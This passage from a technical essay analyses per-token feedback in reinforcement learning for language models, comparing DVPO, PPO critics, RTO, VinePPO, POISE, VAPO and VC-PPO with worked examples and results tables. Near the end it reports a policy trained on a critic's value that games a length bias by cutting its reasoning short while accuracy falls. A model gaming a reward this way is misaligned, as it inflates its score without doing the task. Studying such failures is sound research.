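| 95th percentile | 60.3 |
| 99th percentile | 59.9 |

The lowest values are the least accurate summary in the table, though they should separate good answers from bad ones well if the GVM reliably gave a very low value to the token where an answer went wrong. Extreme values are noisy, and many answers lose without containing one obvious mistake, so this result doesn't rule out useful token-level credit. But the GVM's ability to compare answers seems to come mostly from the general level of its values, which a single score for the whole answer could also express.

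The table leaves out the value at the last token, whose accuracy would have been directly comparable with a reward model's.

### The value model and PPO's critic

Huang and colleagues also compared the GVM with the critic from PPO training. The GVM picked the preferred answer in 68.1% of pairs and the critic in 60.6%. They regard this as evidence that pretraining a value model gives better value estimates than learning them during policy training.

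The test suits the GVM better than the critic. The GVM learned from stored answers by many models, and the test uses more answers of that kind. The critic learned from only one policy's answers, and its returns included KL penalties. There is no reason to expect it to be good at comparing two answers from other models.

Even a perfect critic can fail at this task. Suppose the critic and the GVM both know the weak policy's exact values in the two-token example, and each ranks an answer by the average of its outputs. The critic predicts the value before each token, and the GVM the value after it:

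| Answer | Score | Critic's average | GVM's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-good | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| B-good | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B-bad | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A-bad | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The GVM ranks the answers correctly. The critic ranks B-bad above A-good. It also cannot distinguish a good ending from a bad one, because it makes no prediction after the last token. That missing prediction matters much less in an answer of several hundred tokens, but accurate forecasts for one policy still may not rank finished answers correctly.

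A fairer test would stop the current policy partway through its answers, let it finish each one many times, and check whether the critic's or the GVM's prediction was closer to the average score. The critic would benefit from recent data from that policy, and the GVM from a longer, more stable training run. Either could be more accurate, and the result might change as the policy moved away from its starting point.

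### Too many differences at once

Suppose DVPO's small lead over PPO is real. It could still have at least four causes, each of which needs its own experiment:

| Difference | PPO | DVPO | Experiment that would isolate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training of the feedback model | Bradley-Terry loss on pairs | Temporal-difference loss on scores | Run PPO with the GVM's last-token score as the reward |
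| Density | One quality score per answer, which the critic and GAE turn into token weights | A predicted value for every token | Run DVPO with the GVM's last-token score as the weight on every token |
| Freezing | The critic learns from every batch | The GVM never changes | Start PPO's critic from the GVM, then either freeze it or let it learn |
| Baseline | The critic's value of the prefix | None | Subtract the GVM's previous value in DVPO |

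Huang and colleagues report none of these experiments. Nikulkov's PPO run with a frozen critic is similar to the freezing experiment, and it scored about the same as ordinary PPO. Unlike DVPO, however, that run kept the final score in the update.

The experiment on density matters most for the claim that fine-grained feedback helps. It would use the same GVM, with the same labels and errors on finished answers, and change only the feedback at earlier tokens. For the answer A-good, for example, DVPO with exact values for the weak policy gives A a weight of 0.3 and "good" a weight of 1, while the last-token version gives both a weight of 1. For A-bad, the last-token version gives both tokens a weight of 0, so A's average weight over many rollouts from the weak policy is also 0.3.

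At the start of training, the two versions agree on average if the values are exact, but the token-level version gives A the same weight every time. If the policy later learns to write "good" after A 90% of the time, the last-token version gives A an average of 0.9, while the token-level version still gives it 0.3. The experiment would show whether reducing noise helps more than keeping credit up to date. If both versions trained equally good policies, DVPO's lead over PPO would have to come from something else, such as the GVM's higher accuracy on difficult pairs.

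### Equal settings and unequal tuning

In the first version, Huang and colleagues gave PPO and DVPO the same learning rate, batch size, number of passes over each batch and initial KL coefficient, and called the comparison fair. But equal settings don't ensure that each method performs at its best. For example, doubling every weight in the policy update halves the relative strength of a fixed KL penalty. DVPO weights its updates by raw values and PPO by estimated advantages, so the same coefficient can restrain the two policies to different degrees.

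Huang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient only for DVPO. The best Arena-Hard score in that test equals DVPO's main result on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which suggests that the main comparison uses the best of several DVPO runs. If the test used Llama3-8B-Instruct, DVPO's lowest score, 37.5%, is still above PPO's 36.3%, but by 1.2 points rather than 2.9. PPO might also have gained a point or two if several KL coefficients had been tried for it.

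### Did DVPO learn faster?

In the first version, DVPO's training curve peaked after 25% fewer steps than PPO's on the 3-billion-parameter model and 35% fewer on the 8-billion-parameter one. Each DVPO step also used fewer resources. Huang and colleagues think the pretrained value model (GVM) gives DVPO a warm start, since PPO's critic first has to learn what the GVM learned in pretraining.

That explanation is plausible, but it supports pretraining the value model, not freezing it. PPO with a pretrained critic would get the same head start, and the critic could keep learning. A policy may also settle sooner under a fixed signal simply because the signal doesn't change, and it may settle on a worse answer, as with B-good in the two-token example.

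The step counts are uncertain. They come from one curve per method, and the first version lists PPO's convergence on the larger model as 1,250 steps in one place and 1,200 in another. The current version gives different counts again. DVPO doesn't use a reward model in training, so unless Huang and colleagues scored both policies separately with the same model, the two curves don't measure the same quantity.

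PPO may also have peaked because it ran out of new prompts. The batch size was 8. If that is the total across all eight GPUs, 1,250 steps use 10,000 prompts, about the number set aside for policy training. The peak would then come at the end of one pass through the data, and PPO might have kept improving with more. If each GPU had its own batch of 8, the policy would have seen every prompt about eight times by then, and this explanation would be wrong.

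Huang and colleagues also describe DVPO's curves as smoother and more stable. Some of this is expected, because PPO's critic changes during training and the GVM doesn't. But a smooth curve from one run doesn't show whether a second run would reach the same score, which anyone choosing between the methods needs to know.

### Errors in judging and reporting

The first version includes one more test, in which GPT-4o judged answers to held-out UltraFeedback prompts. Its instructions were to give each answer up to five points. DVPO won more often than the fine-tuned model it started from.

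In one published example, the prompt asked for a comparison of the Harry Potter and Percy Jackson books. GPT-4o gave 3 points to the fine-tuned model's answer, 3 to PPO's and 5 to DVPO's. It reasonably marked PPO's answer down for inaccuracies, since it describes Harry's cupboard under the stairs as a gateway to another world. But DVPO's answer sets the Harry Potter books in a parallel universe, when they take place in modern Britain, and GPT-4o found nothing wrong with it. Mistakes like this average out over many prompts if they are random, but not if the judge consistently overlooks errors in a style that one method tends to produce.

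Some figures in the paper are also inconsistent. In the text, Huang and colleagues report that DVPO improves on the fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Base by 0.2 on MT-Bench and 1.74 on AlpacaEval, but the scores in their table give gains of 0.14 and 1.54. The AlpacaEval score for Llama3-8B-Instruct was 22.92% in the first version of the paper and is different in the current one. These discrepancies are small, but the gap between DVPO and PPO on Llama3-8B-Base is even smaller, at 0.03 on MT-Bench and 0.19 on AlpacaEval.

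Huang and colleagues have released their code, so other groups can repeat the comparison, but they would need more prompts and several seeds. A benchmark like Arena-Hard would need about 4,400 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.9 points at the usual 5% significance level, or about 2,200 if the two policies' results had a correlation of 0.5. The name could cause confusion, because *DVPO* is also the title of a paper on a different method, which learns a distribution of possible values at each token and adjusts it for risk.

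## When does per-token feedback improve training?

In experiments that changed little besides the density of feedback, per-token feedback improved results by a point or two at most, and in some comparisons a single good baseline per prompt did just as well. The comparison of DVPO with PPO can't isolate the effect of denser feedback.

### Sharing out one score

The cheapest way to make feedback denser is to divide the reward model's score among the tokens. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it by attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each earlier token when it computes an output. They take the weights from the reward model's last layer at the point where it produces the score, and rescale them to sum to 1 over the answer. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$ and $c$ is a number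 between 0 and 1, the token earns

$$r_t = c\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y),$$

and the last token also earns the remaining $(1-c)\,r(x,y)$. The rewards add up to the original score for any $c$. The reward model computes the attention weights anyway, so the method costs almost nothing.

Both versions use the same reward model and give each answer the same total score, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of feedback density alone. Chan and colleagues report that the denser version learned faster and more stably in three settings, including dialogue.

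An attention weight measures how much the reward model used a token, not whether the token improved the answer. The weights are never negative, so when an answer's score is positive, every token in it gets a positive reward. A factual error with a high attention weight would get one of the largest rewards.

Chan and colleagues also argue that their method is a form of potential-based shaping and so can't change which policy is best. Their proof assumes that the prefix determines the completion, which is true of greedy decoding but not of sampled answers. The method leaves each answer's total reward unchanged, but PPO weights a token only by the rewards from that token onwards. Suppose $c = 1$, and the reward model splits its attention evenly between the two tokens of B-good but puts 90% of it on the second token of B-bad. Then "good" receives half of 0.6, or 0.30, and "bad" receives 90% of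 0.4, or 0.36. PPO would make "bad" more likely after B, although B-bad is the worse answer, because the other half of B-good's score went to the token B and can't influence the choice of the next token. In this example, "good" receives more than "bad" only when $c$ is below about 0.77.

*RED* (2024) avoids this problem. It runs the reward model on every prefix and rewards each token with the resulting change in score. A prefix's score doesn't depend on what comes later, so this is true potential-based shaping. But RED uses an ordinary reward model without retraining it, and in Nikulkov's tests such models ranked half-finished answers little better than chance. The changes from token to token may therefore be mostly noise. This would slow training but not misdirect it, as long as PPO counts all later rewards in full.

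### Token rewards from DPO

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) introduces reinforced token optimization (RTO), which takes token rewards from a policy trained with DPO and uses them to train a second policy with PPO.

The reason a policy can supply rewards lies in the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty is the reference model, with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives

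$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x),$$

where $\pi^*$ is that best policy and $C(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. DPO trains a policy to approximate $\pi^*$. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the reward splits into one term per token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

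A token earns a positive reward if DPO made it more likely than it was in the reference model. In the two-token example, let the weak policy be the reference model, set $\beta$ to 0.2, and suppose DPO finds $\pi^*$ exactly:

| Token | Advantage under the weak policy | Reward from DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| "good" after A | +0.70 | +0.24 |
| "bad" after A | −0.30 | −0.76 |
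| "good" after B | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| "bad" after B | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The two columns differ on A because $\pi^*$, unlike the weak policy, completes such answers well. These rewards are also advantages, but under $\pi^*$, the policy that training aims to reach. A frozen model of this kind doesn't tie the policy to the behavior of the models that generated the stored data, as long as DPO has found something close to $\pi^*$.

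RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on Arena-Hard. These benchmarks have 805 and 500 prompts, so the standard errors of the differences are at most about 2.5 and 3.2 points. The choice of prompts could therefore explain the gain on Arena-Hard, but is unlikely to explain the one on AlpacaEval 2. RTO also matched PPO with an eighth of the data, and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off.

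These gains are large, but denser feedback isn't the only possible cause. The DPO policy is effectively a second reward model, because its token rewards add up to a score for the finished answer. That score may rank answers differently than PPO's reward model does. A cleaner test would give PPO the DPO policy's total as a single reward at the last token. If PPO then did as well as RTO, the benefit would come from the better score rather than its density.

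Chen and colleagues proposed another source of token scores at ICML 2025, a reward model that learns action values from preference pairs. These scores are closer to DVPO's signal, and they raise the same question of which policy's action values the model learns.

### Measuring values with extra rollouts

For mathematics and code, a verifier can score any number of answers, so a trainer can measure a value instead of predicting it. VinePPO, a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the critic with such measurements. It has the current policy complete an answer several times from each of several intermediate points, then averages the scores for each point. The estimates are unbiased and stay current because they come from the policy being trained.

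Value estimates from sampled completions are noisy. With four completions from each prefix under the weak policy, the standard error is 0.23 for the value after A and 0.17 for the starting value. The weight on A is the difference between these two estimates, so its standard error is about 0.29, nearly three times the size of A's true advantage of −0.1. A single score minus an exact baseline has a standard deviation of 0.46, so the eight extra completions remove less than half of the noise.

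*Bringing Value Models Back* estimates how much computation this would take for answers of about 2,000 tokens, with a measurement every 120 tokens and four completions of about 1,000 tokens per measurement. The completions would total 34 times as many tokens as the answers. Generating a token takes much less computation than training on it, so each training step would take only 4.3 times as much computation as a PPO step and about 8 times as much as a GRPO step.

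The completions don't have to come from the policy in training. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) measures a step's progress as the change in expected success under a second policy. Suppose we train the weak policy and measure progress under the stronger one. A's progress is then +0.2 and B's is −0.2, while their advantages under the weak policy are −0.1 and +0.1. If each token's weight is its own advantage plus $k$ times its progress, training favours A from the first update for any $k$ above 0.5. The weak policy would keep sampling A and learn to finish it, whereas its own advantages alone would have steered it away from A.

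The trainer must add each token's progress to that token's weight alone. If each token also received the progress of all later tokens, the sum would telescope and leave only a baseline. If the second policy always succeeded, however an answer began, it would show no progress at any token. If it succeeded only with methods the trained policy can't learn, it would misdirect training.

### Does the critic rank continuations correctly?

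*Bringing Value Models Back* also contains one of the clearest tests of token-level values in reasoning. Its four methods start from the same 8-billion-parameter base model, share PPO's clipped update, train for 200 steps on the same mathematics problems, and differ only in how they estimate the advantage. Two have no critic: GRPO, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), whose baseline is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. VC-PPO has an ordinary critic with pretraining. In the fourth method, GenAC, the critic is a language model that reasons in text about a partial solution and then rates its chance of success from 0 to 10. The scores are average accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems:

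| Method | Main run (%) | Mean of three runs (%) | Total computation, GRPO = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 50.22 | 49.96 | 1 |
| RLOO | 49.93 | – | – |
| VC-PPO | 50.39 | 50.85 | 2.1 |
| GenAC | 51.90 | – | 4.5 |

In the main runs, the ordinary critic made almost no difference. Over three runs each, VC-PPO averaged 0.9 points more than GRPO, with a standard error of about 0.3, so a small gain is likely, but three runs are too few to be sure. GenAC scored 1.9 points above GRPO's mean and 0.7 above VC-PPO's best run, but it was run only once. More than 80% of GenAC's lead over GRPO comes from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and GRPO did better on AIME 2025.

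GenAC also used 4.5 times as much computation. *Bringing Value Models Back* reports that GenAC needed fewer training steps to overtake the other methods and that its lead was still growing at the end of training. Giving GRPO the same computation would show whether the critic is the best use of it.

The critics differ mainly in how well they compare possible next steps. In a separate test, the policy wrote several candidate segments for each prompt, and 32 completions of each candidate gave its approximate true value. The table shows how often each critic gave its highest rating to the best candidate:

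| Candidates | Guessing (%) | Ordinary critic (%) | GenAC's critic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

Even a perfect critic would score below 100% here, because estimates from 32 completions can be wrong about which of several close candidates is best. But a critic that chooses correctly between two continuations only 60% of the time provides little information about individual steps. Its average error can still be small, because much of the variation in value comes from the difficulty of the problem, which a group average captures without a critic.

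Making a critic larger may not make its predictions more accurate if it outputs each value in a single pass. When critics of this kind, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict one fixed policy's values, their errors hardly fell with size and varied widely between random seeds. The errors of reasoning critics fell steadily with size. *Bringing Value Models Back* relates this difference to a theoretical limit on single-pass networks, which have a fixed number of computing steps. Some value functions probably need more steps, and writing out intermediate reasoning adds them.

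GenAC's gain came from the mildest use of a value model, since training used $\lambda = 1$ and the critic served only as a baseline. In one published example, the critic's rating fell from 0.6 for a correct partial solution to 0.1 after the policy wrongly rejected a valid solution. If the answer ends in failure, the faulty step gets a weight of −0.6, as does any correct step just before it with the same rating. The segments after the mistake get only −0.1. The critic thus reduces the penalty on tokens that came too late to matter, but only averaging over many answers separates the mistake from the good steps before it.

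### How long are the answers?

The last example shows why length matters. Suppose half of the answers to a question succeed, and one answer makes a fatal error after 500 of its 5,000 tokens. With a single baseline of 0.5, each of the 4,500 later tokens gets a weight of −0.5, although none of them could still change the result. With an exact critic, they get 0. In general, at a prefix with value $V(s)$, a baseline $b$ gives weights with a mean square of

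$$\text{Var}(r \mid s) + \big(V(s) - b\big)^2.$$

The second term is the extra noise from using one baseline for the whole answer. It is small while the outcome is still uncertain. In the two-token example, it adds only 0.01 to a variance of 0.21 at the token after A. It grows when an early step largely decides the result and many tokens follow.

The most striking result in favour of critics comes from long answers. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model at ByteDance and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They compared their method with published critic-free results from the same starting model, including those of DAPO, a descendant of GRPO:

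| Method | Score on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting $\lambda$ to answer length | 45 |
| VAPO without a wider upper clip | 46 |
| VAPO without token-level averaging of the loss | 53 |
| VAPO without an extra imitation loss on correct answers | 54 |
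| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |

Luck in training is unlikely to explain VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO, since three VAPO runs all reached 60 or 61. But VAPO differs from standard PPO in seven ways, some of which don't involve the critic. DAPO already had the wider clip and token-level averaging but not the imitation loss, and without that loss VAPO's lead shrinks to 4 points. Even those 4 points don't measure the effect of the critic alone, because the two methods also choose their training prompts differently.

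Three of the seven changes in the table concern the value model or its use, and removing any one of them drops VAPO's score below that of DAPO, which has no critic. Per-token feedback therefore produced a worse long-answer policy than training without a critic unless all three changes were in place.

The adjustment of $\lambda$ shows how the details depend on length. At the usual $\lambda = 0.95$, the changes in value that enter a token's weight count for about as much as 20 full-strength changes, however long the answer is. The final score of an answer reaches a token 100 places earlier with a factor of only 0.006. For an answer of $l$ tokens, VAPO instead sets

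$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l},$$

which stretches this window to 5% of the answer: 50 tokens in an answer of 1,000, and 500 in an answer of 10,000. Even then, the final score reaches a token in the middle of the answer with a factor below 0.0001. For most tokens, VAPO's critic is a replacement for the advantage, while GenAC's is a baseline. VAPO can afford this because its critic learns from the full final scores of new answers throughout training. DVPO's frozen model has the same role without that correction.

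A critic doesn't guarantee an advantage on long answers either. Yue and colleagues note that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier reasoning model trained with PPO and a critic, only matched critic-free methods.

### Is one good baseline per prompt enough?

A critic estimates how hard the prompt is and tracks how well the answer is going. Only the tracking requires a value at every token, but a 2026 experiment suggests that much of the critic's benefit may come from estimating the prompt's difficulty.

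*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates the baseline from the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Its method, POISE, averages these states over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning. A linear regression then predicts the expected score from these averages and three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next tokens. Refitting the regression at every step takes almost no computation. The prediction is a single number, and every token in the answer gets the same weight.

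The baseline for an answer must not depend on that answer. If the regression used the answer's own reasoning, it could predict a score near 1 for a correct answer, and subtracting that would leave almost no reward for success. POISE therefore samples two answers to each prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other. In a test on mathematics, the full method scored 50.1%. A version that sampled one answer per prompt and used that answer's own hidden states scored 40.7%. Another one-answer version, which used only the prompt's hidden states, scored 47.5%, so sampling fewer answers can't explain the whole drop.

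Choi and colleagues trained two models on problems from six domains, including mathematics, code and logic, and tested them on 17 benchmarks. All methods used the same number of answers in each update:

| Method | Baseline | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B (%) | OLMo-3-7B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | Score of the other answer | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | Average score of the group | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
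| PPO | Critic's value at every token | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | Predicted value of the prompt | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

PPO with a token-level critic beat both critic-free methods by 0.5 to 1.4 points, but POISE, which does not distinguish between tokens, did slightly better than PPO. On mathematics alone, POISE scored 50.1% and PPO 49.3%. The best-controlled comparison in the table is between POISE and RLOO, which differ only in their baselines. POISE's better estimate for each prompt raised scores by 1.7 and 1.6 points.

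POISE's lead over PPO does not show that token-level values are useless. On Qwen3-4B, the lead comes entirely from the two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.3% and PPO 13.5%. PPO is ahead by about 0.2 points on the other 15. On OLMo-3-7B, the lead comes entirely from the two science benchmarks. With no repeated runs, the fairest reading is a tie. A tie still counts against the token-level critic, because it takes much more compute to train.

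PPO's critic may have been too inaccurate for its per-token feedback to help. Choi and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they expect that extending their method to individual tokens would help, particularly in long reasoning. GenAC's results are consistent with this, since its critic ranked continuations better than an ordinary critic and the policy it trained scored higher.

### Many prompts or many answers?

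The value of a critic also depends on what the alternative would cost. With a fixed number of answers $B$ in a batch, the groups that GRPO and DAPO sample leave room for fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues work out what this does to the noise. For $m$ answers per prompt and a fixed baseline, the covariance of the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{1}{B}\big(\Sigma_w + m\,\Sigma_b\big).$$

Here $\Sigma_w$ measures how much the gradient varies between answers to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ measures how much the average gradient varies between prompts. Only the $\Sigma_b$ term grows with $m$, so one answer per prompt gives the least noise if a good baseline is available from another source. When both settings used the same baselines, eight answers per prompt gave noisier gradients than one. The gap was wider when the batch mixed several subjects, because gradients differ more between prompts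 on different subjects.

VAPO, by contrast, scored higher when prompts were repeated. With 8,192 answers per batch, it scored 60 when 512 prompts were sampled 16 times each and 55 when 8,192 prompts were sampled once each. Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same question. VAPO trained only on mathematics and still had 512 different prompts in every batch, so repetition could do less harm. The formula also describes the noise of a single update, while the final score depends on everything the policy learns over thousands of updates.

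A pretrained value model offers a compromise, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *$V_{0.5}$*, show. Their starting point is $V_0$, the frozen model that estimates a policy's chance of success on a prompt from a sample of its recent results. The new method checks this estimate against a few rollouts. With scores of +1 for success and −1 for failure, let $V$ be the frozen model's prediction and $\bar v$ the average score of $k$ answers. The baseline is

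$$w\,\bar v + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{D}{D + 1/k}, \qquad D = \max\!\Big(0,\; (\bar v - V)^2 - \tfrac{1}{k}\Big).$$

The term $1/k$ is the largest variance that the average of $k$ such scores can have. If noise of this size could explain the gap between the prediction and the average, $w$ is 0 and the method uses only the prediction. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of success, so $V = 0.6$, and all four answers fail. Then $D$ is 2.31, $w$ is 0.90, and the baseline falls to −0.84. The method also samples more answers when the prediction and the average disagree, up to about 16 per prompt.

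With 4 or 8 answers per prompt, this baseline led to better results on mathematics than GRPO with 16, for the same total number of answers per step. With 1 or 2, training failed to converge, and the formula suggests why. If the true chance of success is 50% and the frozen model predicts it perfectly, two answers will still be both right or both wrong half the time. Each time, the method treats this as evidence against a correct prediction and moves the baseline halfway towards the average. Four answers all agree only one time in eight, so this error is less frequent.

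Zhang and colleagues claim a gain of over 10% for the full method but show it only in training curves. GRPO had a small KL penalty that their method lacked, so the baseline wasn't the only difference. The frozen value model had also learned from training runs of the same 4-billion-parameter model used as the policy, which makes this an easy case for a value model meant to work with any policy. Its pretraining took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs, four times as many GPUs as the policy training used. Still, the result shows a frozen value model improving a policy while the scores of new answers limit the effect of its errors. Like POISE, the method uses one value for the whole answer.

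## When does per-token feedback mislead the policy?

Training with a critic can work worse than training without one. In Yue and colleagues' VAPO paper, standard PPO scored far below GRPO, which has no critic. A month earlier, their group at ByteDance had traced PPO's failure to the values its critic assigned to unfinished answers.

### A critic that starts as a reward model

PPO for language models commonly sets $\lambda$ to 0.95 and starts the critic from a copy of the reward model. Both *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describe this initialisation. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the combination fails when answers contain long reasoning. Answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy on competition problems fell. The score came from a verifier, which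 is unlikely to favour short answers, so the cause probably lay in the token weights.

A reward model's training ignores its outputs before the last token. Yuan and colleagues observed that these outputs tend to be lower the less complete the answer is. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports a similar pattern in summarisation, where a critic copied from the reward model gives negative values to most tokens other than the one that ends the text. From the first token onwards, a correct value would be close to the average final score.

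The advantage formula turns this error into a reward for stopping. Suppose a verifier gives +1 or −1 and the policy is right half the time, so the true value is 0 throughout a 1,000-token answer. The critic instead starts at −1 and rises by 0.001 per token until it reaches 0. Each one-step change $\delta_t$ is then +0.001, although no token has improved anything. GAE adds up these changes, so a token $n$ places before the end gets an average weight of

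$$0.001\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{n-1}) = 0.001\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, this is close to 0.02 for most of the answer and falls to zero over about the last 60 tokens. Early tokens therefore have inflated advantages, which Yuan and colleagues blame for the shortening.

The token that ends the answer gets a different bonus from one that continues it at the same position, so the bonus doesn't cancel like a baseline, as it would if it depended only on position. After 500 tokens, the critic's value is −0.5. If the policy stops there, the final score arrives immediately, and the average weight is $0 - (-0.5) = +0.5$. If it continues, the average weight is only 0.02, because $\lambda$ shrinks almost all of the later rise. Training therefore makes stopping more likely, even though both choices lead to the same expected score. If stopping early cut the chance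 of a correct answer from 50% to 30%, the expected score would drop to −0.4, but the average weight on stopping would still be +0.1.

At $\lambda = 1$, continuing would also get +0.5 and the preference for stopping would disappear. The collapse therefore requires both wrong values and a $\lambda$ below 1. Yuan and colleagues argue that GAE can use any value function without biasing the policy update, but this is true only at $\lambda = 1$. Their derivation correctly drops the value of the current prefix, which is a baseline, but the values of later prefixes remain in the sum when $\lambda$ is below 1.

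### Why new data corrects the critic slowly

New rollouts should correct the critic's early values. They would do so quickly if every prediction had the final score as its target, but many implementations compute the target with the same $\lambda$ as the policy's weights:

$$V_{\text{target}}(s_t) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V_\psi(s_{t+l}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}\, r(x,y)$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first term is mostly an average of the critic's own predictions over the next 20 or so tokens. For a token 200 places before the end, the final score is multiplied by about 0.00004. In the example, the target for an early prefix is only 0.02 higher than the critic's current, wrong prediction. Correcting an error of 1 would take about 50 rounds even if the critic fitted every target exactly, and the policy could stop producing long reasoning well before then.

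DVPO's value model avoids the faulty start because it learns from every token before policy training begins. Its temporal-difference loss spreads the score even more slowly, but the stored answers don't change while the value model trains, so the score has time to reach the earlier tokens.

### What the two repairs achieved

Yuan and colleagues' repaired version, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy, with the final score as the target at every token. Once policy training starts, the critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, while the policy's weights keep a lower $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues tested it on AIME problems with a 32-billion-parameter model and two limits on context length:

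| Method | AIME, 8k tokens (%) | AIME, 16k tokens (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | – |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$ | 29.4 | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

At the shorter limit, PPO scored 5.6 and VC-PPO scored 41.9. The headline score of 49.0 is for VC-PPO at the longer limit. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8, which suggests that most of the rise from 5.6 to 41.9 came from removing damage that the critic had caused. After pretraining, answers no longer collapsed in length.

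The amount of critic pretraining mattered too. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic, but each setting was run only once, so the drop could also be chance. Their table doesn't include a run with no pretraining, but VAPO's score collapsed when the critic wasn't pretrained.

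The row without separate values of $\lambda$ is harder to interpret. Three of its four benchmark scores exactly match those of a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both the critic and the policy. If the two runs used the same setting, the comparison shows that the policy benefits from a lower $\lambda$, but it doesn't test how much harm a critic target with $\lambda = 0.95$ would do.

That comparison is also evidence in favour of per-token feedback. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, lowering the policy's $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 raised the AIME score from 29.4 to 41.9. The score was 41.3 at 0.95 and fell to 34.3 at 0.9. Relying partly on the critic's later values therefore helped when those values were reasonably accurate, although Yuan and colleagues again ran each setting only once.

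A bad critic does less damage at $\lambda = 1$. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on Linux terminal tasks, with $\lambda = 1$ throughout. In an early run, the critic's explained variance began at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps, so subtracting its predictions added noise at those steps. The policy's score on a held-out benchmark still rose from 43.8% to 47.2%. In separate runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, a faster-learning critic reached positive explained variance at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that they should look at the tasks and the reward rather than the critic. A critic can only predict differences that the reward records, and on many of their hard tasks, every attempt had originally received zero reward.

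Li and colleagues instead attribute PPO's instability on long reasoning to taking several gradient steps per batch. In their records, 23 of 29 runs that took several steps failed, compared with 8 of 45 runs that took one. But the runs also differed in their starting policies, rewards and batch sizes. Their final recipe also uses $\lambda = 1$ and trains the critic alone for the first 30 steps, much the same repairs as in VC-PPO. Their results therefore don't rule out the mechanism that Yuan and colleagues describe.

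### A critic as the only reward

In the frozen-critic experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues used the critic in a riskier way. Their method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), replaces the verifier with the critic during the last stage of training. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 45,000 worked solutions, then trained it for 800 steps of ordinary PPO with a verifier, during which the critic learned from 563,200 verified rollouts. For the last stage, they took the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800.

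Each later rollout then gets a reward $\hat r$ based on the critic's value at the last token, and the critic's earlier values serve as the baseline:

$$\hat A_t = \hat r(x,y) - V_\psi(s_t)$$

Only this final stage is "reward-free". Its first 300 steps use about 307,000 unlabelled rollouts, fewer than the labelled rollouts used to train the critic.

The critic's value at the last token predicted correctness well, but it also depended on length. The average value fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those cut off at the length limit. Most of that fall was justified, since accuracy fell from 92% to 14%. But the average value also fell among correct answers alone, from 0.92 to 0.61. For answers to the same problem with the same outcome, length and value had a correlation of −0.43.

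This bias against long answers is a natural result of training a network to forecast. A perfect judge would give every correct answer 1, whatever its length. When a network can't tell whether an answer is correct, using length reduces its squared error, because long answers in its training data were usually wrong. Length becomes misleading once training rewards short answers, because the policy can shorten an answer without making it more correct.

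When Li and colleagues used the raw value as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning, and its answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average value rose from 0.19 to 0.70 above the true accuracy, while validation accuracy fell 17 points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic. With the final pair, answers became 35% shorter in 87 steps.

### Correcting the length bias

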